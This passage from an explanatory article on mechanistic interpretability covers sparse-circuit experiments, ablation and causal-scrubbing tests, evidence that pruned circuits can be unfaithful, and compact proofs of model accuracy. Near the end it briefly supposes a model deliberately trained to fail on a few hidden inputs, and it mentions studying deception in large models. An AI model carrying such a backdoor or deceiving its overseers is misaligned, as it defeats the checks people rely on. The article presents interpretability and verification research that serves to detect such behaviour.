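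The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicts ordinary code equally well. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the first MLP layer detect an opening quotation mark and its type, and an attention head in a later layer finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the text. Ablating a task's circuit while keeping the rest of the model ruined performance on that task.

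### An error that the circuit predicted

In another task, the model has to close a Python list with "]" if it is flat and "]]" if it is nested. The circuit marks every opening bracket, and an attention head averages these marks over all the tokens so far. A second head compares the average with a threshold, and the model writes "]]" if the average is above it.

An average is a poor way to count because it also depends on the length of the text. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.15.

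| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | ] | ] |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | ]] | ]] |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | ] | ]] |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | ]] | ] |

The team predicted both kinds of error from the circuit and then produced them in the model. The unpruned model closed long nested lists wrongly, as did dense models of similar ability. Shlegeris had proposed judging explanations by whether they help people find inputs that fool a model, and the circuit explanation helped the team find such inputs.

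The explanation is still not complete. A later attention layer amplifies the averaged signal, and a late MLP layer also contributes. The team left both out of the circuit and multiplied two activations by constants to compensate. To check that the attention layer's contribution was redundant, they replaced it with a linear function of the earlier signal. The loss on ordinary code rose by 0.0007 nats, compared with 0.004 when they set the contribution to zero, so the linear function accounted for roughly four-fifths of its effect. The team interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

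### Two conditions from causal scrubbing

In an appendix, Gao and colleagues wrote that their circuits did not fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing, which they divided into two conditions.

1. If an explanation gives two values of a node the same meaning, they must be interchangeable. For example, if a neuron is above some value exactly when a variable contains a string, then any ordinary value above that level should work equally well.
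2. If an explanation calls a node irrelevant, any value that the node takes on the training text must be an acceptable replacement.

They tested something close to the first condition by setting each node in a circuit to whichever of two values was nearer its normal activation. The circuits could still perform some tasks but not others. The node that tracks list depth, for instance, needs three values, one each for text outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list. Sparser weights made circuits smaller but generally made this test harder to pass.

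This test is also weaker than the condition in one respect, because the node's own activation determines which of the two values it gets, regardless of the researcher's label. A neuron labelled "inside a string" could therefore pass perfectly while detecting something else. In causal scrubbing, the replacement would depend on the label, so a wrong label could lower the score.

The team used mean ablation instead of resampling for the second condition. In early experiments, they had found that this condition alone, with resampling, was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, though they gave no figures. They called mean ablation a strictly weaker test, but that isn't always true, because a node's mean can be a value that the node never takes and that the rest of the model handles badly.

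### The defence of mean ablation

Redwood had objected that mean ablation produces abnormal activations, shifts the measured performance unpredictably and removes variation that a model may need. Gao and colleagues replied that abnormal activations matter only if the circuit depends on the ablated nodes, in which case they should lower the score much more often than they raise it. They argued that unpredictable shifts might make the scores noisier but were unlikely to make circuits look better than they are. They answered the objection about lost variation by pointing out that ablating the circuit itself destroyed performance.

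They also argued that mean ablation finds more complete circuits than patching between matched prompts. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching between them would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name.

This last argument is correct, but it doesn't count against causal scrubbing. The second condition draws replacements from the whole training text, where variable names differ, so this resampling would also reveal the copying. The check for missing variation is incomplete too. In Redwood's dropout example, M3 takes over when M2 is inactive. A circuit of M1 and M3 could therefore pass when M2 is ablated, and ablating that circuit would still ruin the model's performance if the model needs M1. The circuit would then pass both tests even though the intact model doesn't use it.

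*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) gives the defence better support. It compared zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling on a signal that language models broadcast internally. On questions that required combining information, all three reduced the number of right answers, by 205 to 293 per run. On local questions, which seem to depend much less on the broadcast, zero and mean ablation changed the number by between −14 and +17, while resampling reduced it by 8 to 76. On these questions, resampling added wrong information as well as removing the right information, so failing the second condition doesn't always mean that a circuit leaves out something useful.

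The argument that abnormal activations usually hurt performance is harder to accept, because the pruning algorithm tries many combinations of ablated nodes and keeps the ones with low loss. Even if abnormal activations rarely help, this search can find the combinations in which they do. The argument would be reasonable if someone had chosen the circuit first and ablated the rest of the model afterwards.

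The score is also lenient because, after pruning, the team fitted a scale and a shift to the circuit's final logits before measuring the loss. They were unsure whether this was justified in general. Suppose the full model puts the right completion 2 logits ahead on every prompt, and the circuit puts it only 0.5 ahead. The circuit's loss is 0.47, far above the target. If the team multiplies its logits by 4, the loss falls to 0.13 and the circuit passes, even though it produced only a quarter of the full model's logit difference before scaling.

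### Circuits that the model doesn't use

In February 2026, Jacob Drori published a replication, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*. He trained two-layer models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. He then tested whether the circuits matched the models they came from and found four kinds of mismatch.

- **A nonsense task:** he asked for a circuit that continues "when rita went to the woods," with "when" and the same sentence about a man with "is". About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy. The real task, choosing "she" or "he", took about 10.
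- **Missing attention:** in the full model, a head that helps choose the pronoun attends strongly to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attends equally to every token. The circuit works because it kept only channels that are nearly silent on everything except names.
- **Changed roles:** one node is active on men's names in the full model and on women's names, with the opposite sign, in the circuit.
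- **Different answers on new prompts:** he pruned a model on sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the two people always had opposite genders. When both people had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time. Many of the circuits were almost always wrong, because they had learned to choose the gender opposite to the second name.

The circuits in the last test came from 100 pruning runs that differed only in their random starting points and the order of the data. Of these runs, 77 reached the target loss of 0.15, and the test used only circuits from those runs.

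Drori also noticed that pruning shrinks the residual stream, so the model's final rescaling step amplifies what remains. Keeping the rescaling at its original strength made the circuits much larger. This change improved the circuits' answers on same-gender sentences in one model but worsened them in a smaller model, so amplification was only part of the problem.

These experiments used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits than mean ablation in Drori's models, though he thought mean ablation might have given more faithful ones. One commenter's group had generally found that mean ablation gave smaller circuits. The results therefore don't show how often OpenAI's own circuits have these faults, and its bracket circuit did predict errors in the unpruned model. Drori blamed the pruning algorithm rather than sparse training. He recommended first choosing a better measure of faithfulness,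 then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. Causal scrubbing seemed to him on the right track but "possibly too strict".

### Letting an opponent choose what to ablate

A commenter on Drori's post who works on splitting up models' weights had seen similar results and suggested that, in a large graph, the pruning algorithm can remove sets of important nodes whose effects cancel in exactly the way the task requires. Suppose one omitted node raises the right answer's logit by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Both look irrelevant because removing them together changes nothing, even though removing either one alone would change the logit by 3. The commenter proposed an opponent that chooses which of the omitted nodes to ablate so as to do the most damage. It would have to make the same choice for a whole batch of prompts, or it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting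 noise on individual inputs.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, used an opponent of this kind to take apart a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of many simple pieces,

$$W \approx \sum_c \mathbf{u}_c \mathbf{v}_c^\top$$

where each piece reads one direction of its input and writes to one direction of its output. Training pushed the pieces towards two goals. On any given input, the model should need only a few of them, and its output should stay about the same when the opponent weakens or removes any combination of the others.

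This resembles the adversarial version of causal scrubbing that Redwood proposed but never finished. It is much harder to pass than a test that ablates all the unneeded parts together, since every set of pieces that includes the needed ones has to work. But it corresponds only to the second condition, because the opponent removes pieces and doesn't test claims about what they represent. The team described many of the pieces in words and found that those in attention layers usually span several heads. As a separate check on their understanding, they rewrote by hand part of how the model handles emotions, and its predictions changed as they intended.

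Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested descriptions directly. They removed one weight at a time and found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short Python functions to describe those places, for example "the previous token is a quotation mark". To test a function $f$, the team removed the weight everywhere except where $f$ was true:

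$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_0}$$

Here $L_0$ is the original loss, $L_{\text{removed}}$ is the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ is the loss with the weight present only where the description applies. If these are 2.000, 2.010 and 2.002, recovery is 80%. The team also ran the reverse test, with the weight present only where the description did not apply. A description passed if recovery was at least 75% in the first test and at most 25% in the reverse test, and if the description applied to no more than half of the text.

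| Model | Nonzero weights with a description that held up on new text |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Dense version of Drori's model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

These results depend on whether the descriptions are right, unlike a faithfulness score for a circuit. They support OpenAI's claim that sparse training makes a model easier to understand, but even in OpenAI's own model, most of the nonzero weights had no description that passed. The team also tested each weight separately, and descriptions that pass individually might do badly together, as happened in the induction experiments.

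Some researchers use the name "causal scrubbing" for less demanding tests. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (2026) uses it for a test on a network that decodes speech from brain activity. The researchers kept the activations in a small region and replaced the rest with activations from a random example. This tests whether the rest can be replaced, but not what the region represents.

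### The cost of sparse models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fast at multiplying full blocks of numbers, but they lose most of that speed when the nonzero weights are scattered. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao called this a "terrible cost", which he accepted because weight sparsity guaranteed that the parts of the model interact in only a few places. A year after the original paper, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed it as a challenge to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

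OpenAI's team therefore didn't expect to build a leading model this way. They tried training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In one experiment they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second experiment, on colons in Python code, had a weaker effect in the expected direction. With bridges, researchers might study a large model's behaviour on one important subject, such as deception, without explaining the rest of the model.

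### Turning an explanation into a proof

The tests described so far all run a model on examples. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead used explanations to prove that a model's accuracy is at least a certain level. Lawrence Chan co-wrote both this paper and the write-up of causal scrubbing.

They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head and no MLP layers. The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, and copies what it attends to. For the input 20, 21, 22, 23, the number 23 gets 71% of the attention. A number's position hardly matters.

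There are $64^4$ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can run a model on all of them. This proves the model's exact accuracy, but the proof is very long and requires no understanding of the model. The explanation makes shorter proofs possible. Since attention takes a weighted average, the team could show that a mixture of wrong numbers is never worse than the worst of them alone. To certify the input 7, 50, 23, 12, for example, they only need to check sequences that contain 50, the final 12 and either 7 or 23, but not both. Each of these simpler sequences helps to certify many inputs.

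Even shorter proofs treat parts of the model separately and assume the worst about how they combine. Gross and colleagues call this "pessimal ablation", the opposite of optimal ablation. Suppose the explained part of a model puts the right answer 3 logits ahead. If the unexplained part can change this lead by at most 2, the answer is certainly right, but if it can change the lead by 4, the proof has to count the answer as wrong, even if such a large change almost never happens.

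| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 95.3% | $2^{25}$ |
| Also treat parts of the model separately | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |
| The same, without one refinement | 34.9% | $2^{21}$ |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. The refinement in the last two rows shows how understanding a model can improve a proof without extra computation. Suppose two parts of a model contribute −10 and +11 on one kind of input, and +10 and −9 on another. Their sum is always 1. A proof that takes the worst case of each part separately gets −10 − 9 = −19. If the researchers know that both parts depend on the kind of input, they can add the two contributions for each kind before taking the worst case, which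 is then 1.

### What a proof adds to sampling

Sampling gives a better estimate of average accuracy than a proof does. Ten thousand random inputs would measure the accuracy of one of these models to within about 0.06 percentage points, whereas the bound from the second proof is nearly five points too low. But a sample gives little information about rare failures. If a model failed on only five particular inputs, perhaps because someone had trained it to, a sample of 10,000 would have a 0.3% chance of including any of them. The proof certifies about 16 million inputs with no sampling error, so any failures must be among the remaining 790,000, most of which the model gets right but the proof can't settle.

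A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee either, because the team proved that its calculation gives a valid lower limit for any model of this type. A mistake about how the model works can only make that limit lower than it needs to be. In causal scrubbing, however, gains on some inputs can hide a mistake.

Compact proofs also account for how vague a hypothesis is, which Redwood never managed to include in its score. A hypothesis that treats the whole model as one node gets 100% under causal scrubbing. The equivalent proof runs the model on every input, so it has the best possible accuracy but the worst possible length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to judge an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. The evidence that more faithful explanations give tighter limits is weaker. Some of the proofs simplify attention to a single pattern, and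 their limits were tighter for models that follow the pattern more closely, but in the clearest case, how closely a model followed the pattern explained only 41% of the variation.

### Why the proofs don't scale yet

The main obstacle is that small errors grow when a proof has to assume the worst at every step. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the largest possible error after layer $l$, a typical argument gives

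$$\varepsilon_l \le K \varepsilon_{l-1} + \eta$$

where $\eta$ is the new error in that layer and $K$ is the most that the layer can magnify an old one. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $K = 3$, the limit after 12 layers is about 2,700, which is useless. The real errors mostly don't line up in the worst way, but Gross and colleagues suspected that there is often no short explanation of why they don't. They had this problem even in their one-layer models, when they simplified four matrices separately before multiplying them. As a possible solution they suggested replacing worst-case proofs with ARC's heuristic arguments.

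Someone also has to write a new proof for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate this using crosscoders, which are networks that represent the activations in many layers with one shared set of features. In principle, a single procedure could turn any crosscoder into a proof about its model. The errors are still too large for the proof to guarantee anything about a complete model, but the bounds for a single MLP layer are meaningful.

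The largest errors came from features that interact inside a neuron, so the researchers trained crosscoders to avoid such interactions. In one layer of a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, they kept only the strongest feature at each neuron. This preserved 63% of the loss that the full crosscoder recovered, compared with 10% for a standard crosscoder. (Here 0% is the loss with that MLP layer set to zero.)

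Other researchers have settled for guarantees that hold only near a single input. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify statements about attention, such as which tokens receive the most, for every small change to an input within a fixed range. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how far sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which many circuits depend on, can differ from the real model when synonyms replace words in a sentence.

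Replacing even one word with a synonym could change the explanation. Ladner and Althoff compared the 20 most active features before and after the change, and divided the number of features in both lists by the number in either list. For a GPT-2 transcoder, the average across layers was 0.79 after one synonym replacement and 0.54 after a complete rephrasing. For a GPT-2 sparse autoencoder, it was 0.37 and 0.13. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, because its predicted next word changed after 21% of the single-synonym replacements.

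Retraining a sparse autoencoder to keep its guaranteed error small lowered the limit on that error by about 90%. The researchers could still prove that only two or three of the top 20 features would survive every permitted change. Their software also had to check each layer separately, because it can't yet follow all the possible changes through a complete language model.
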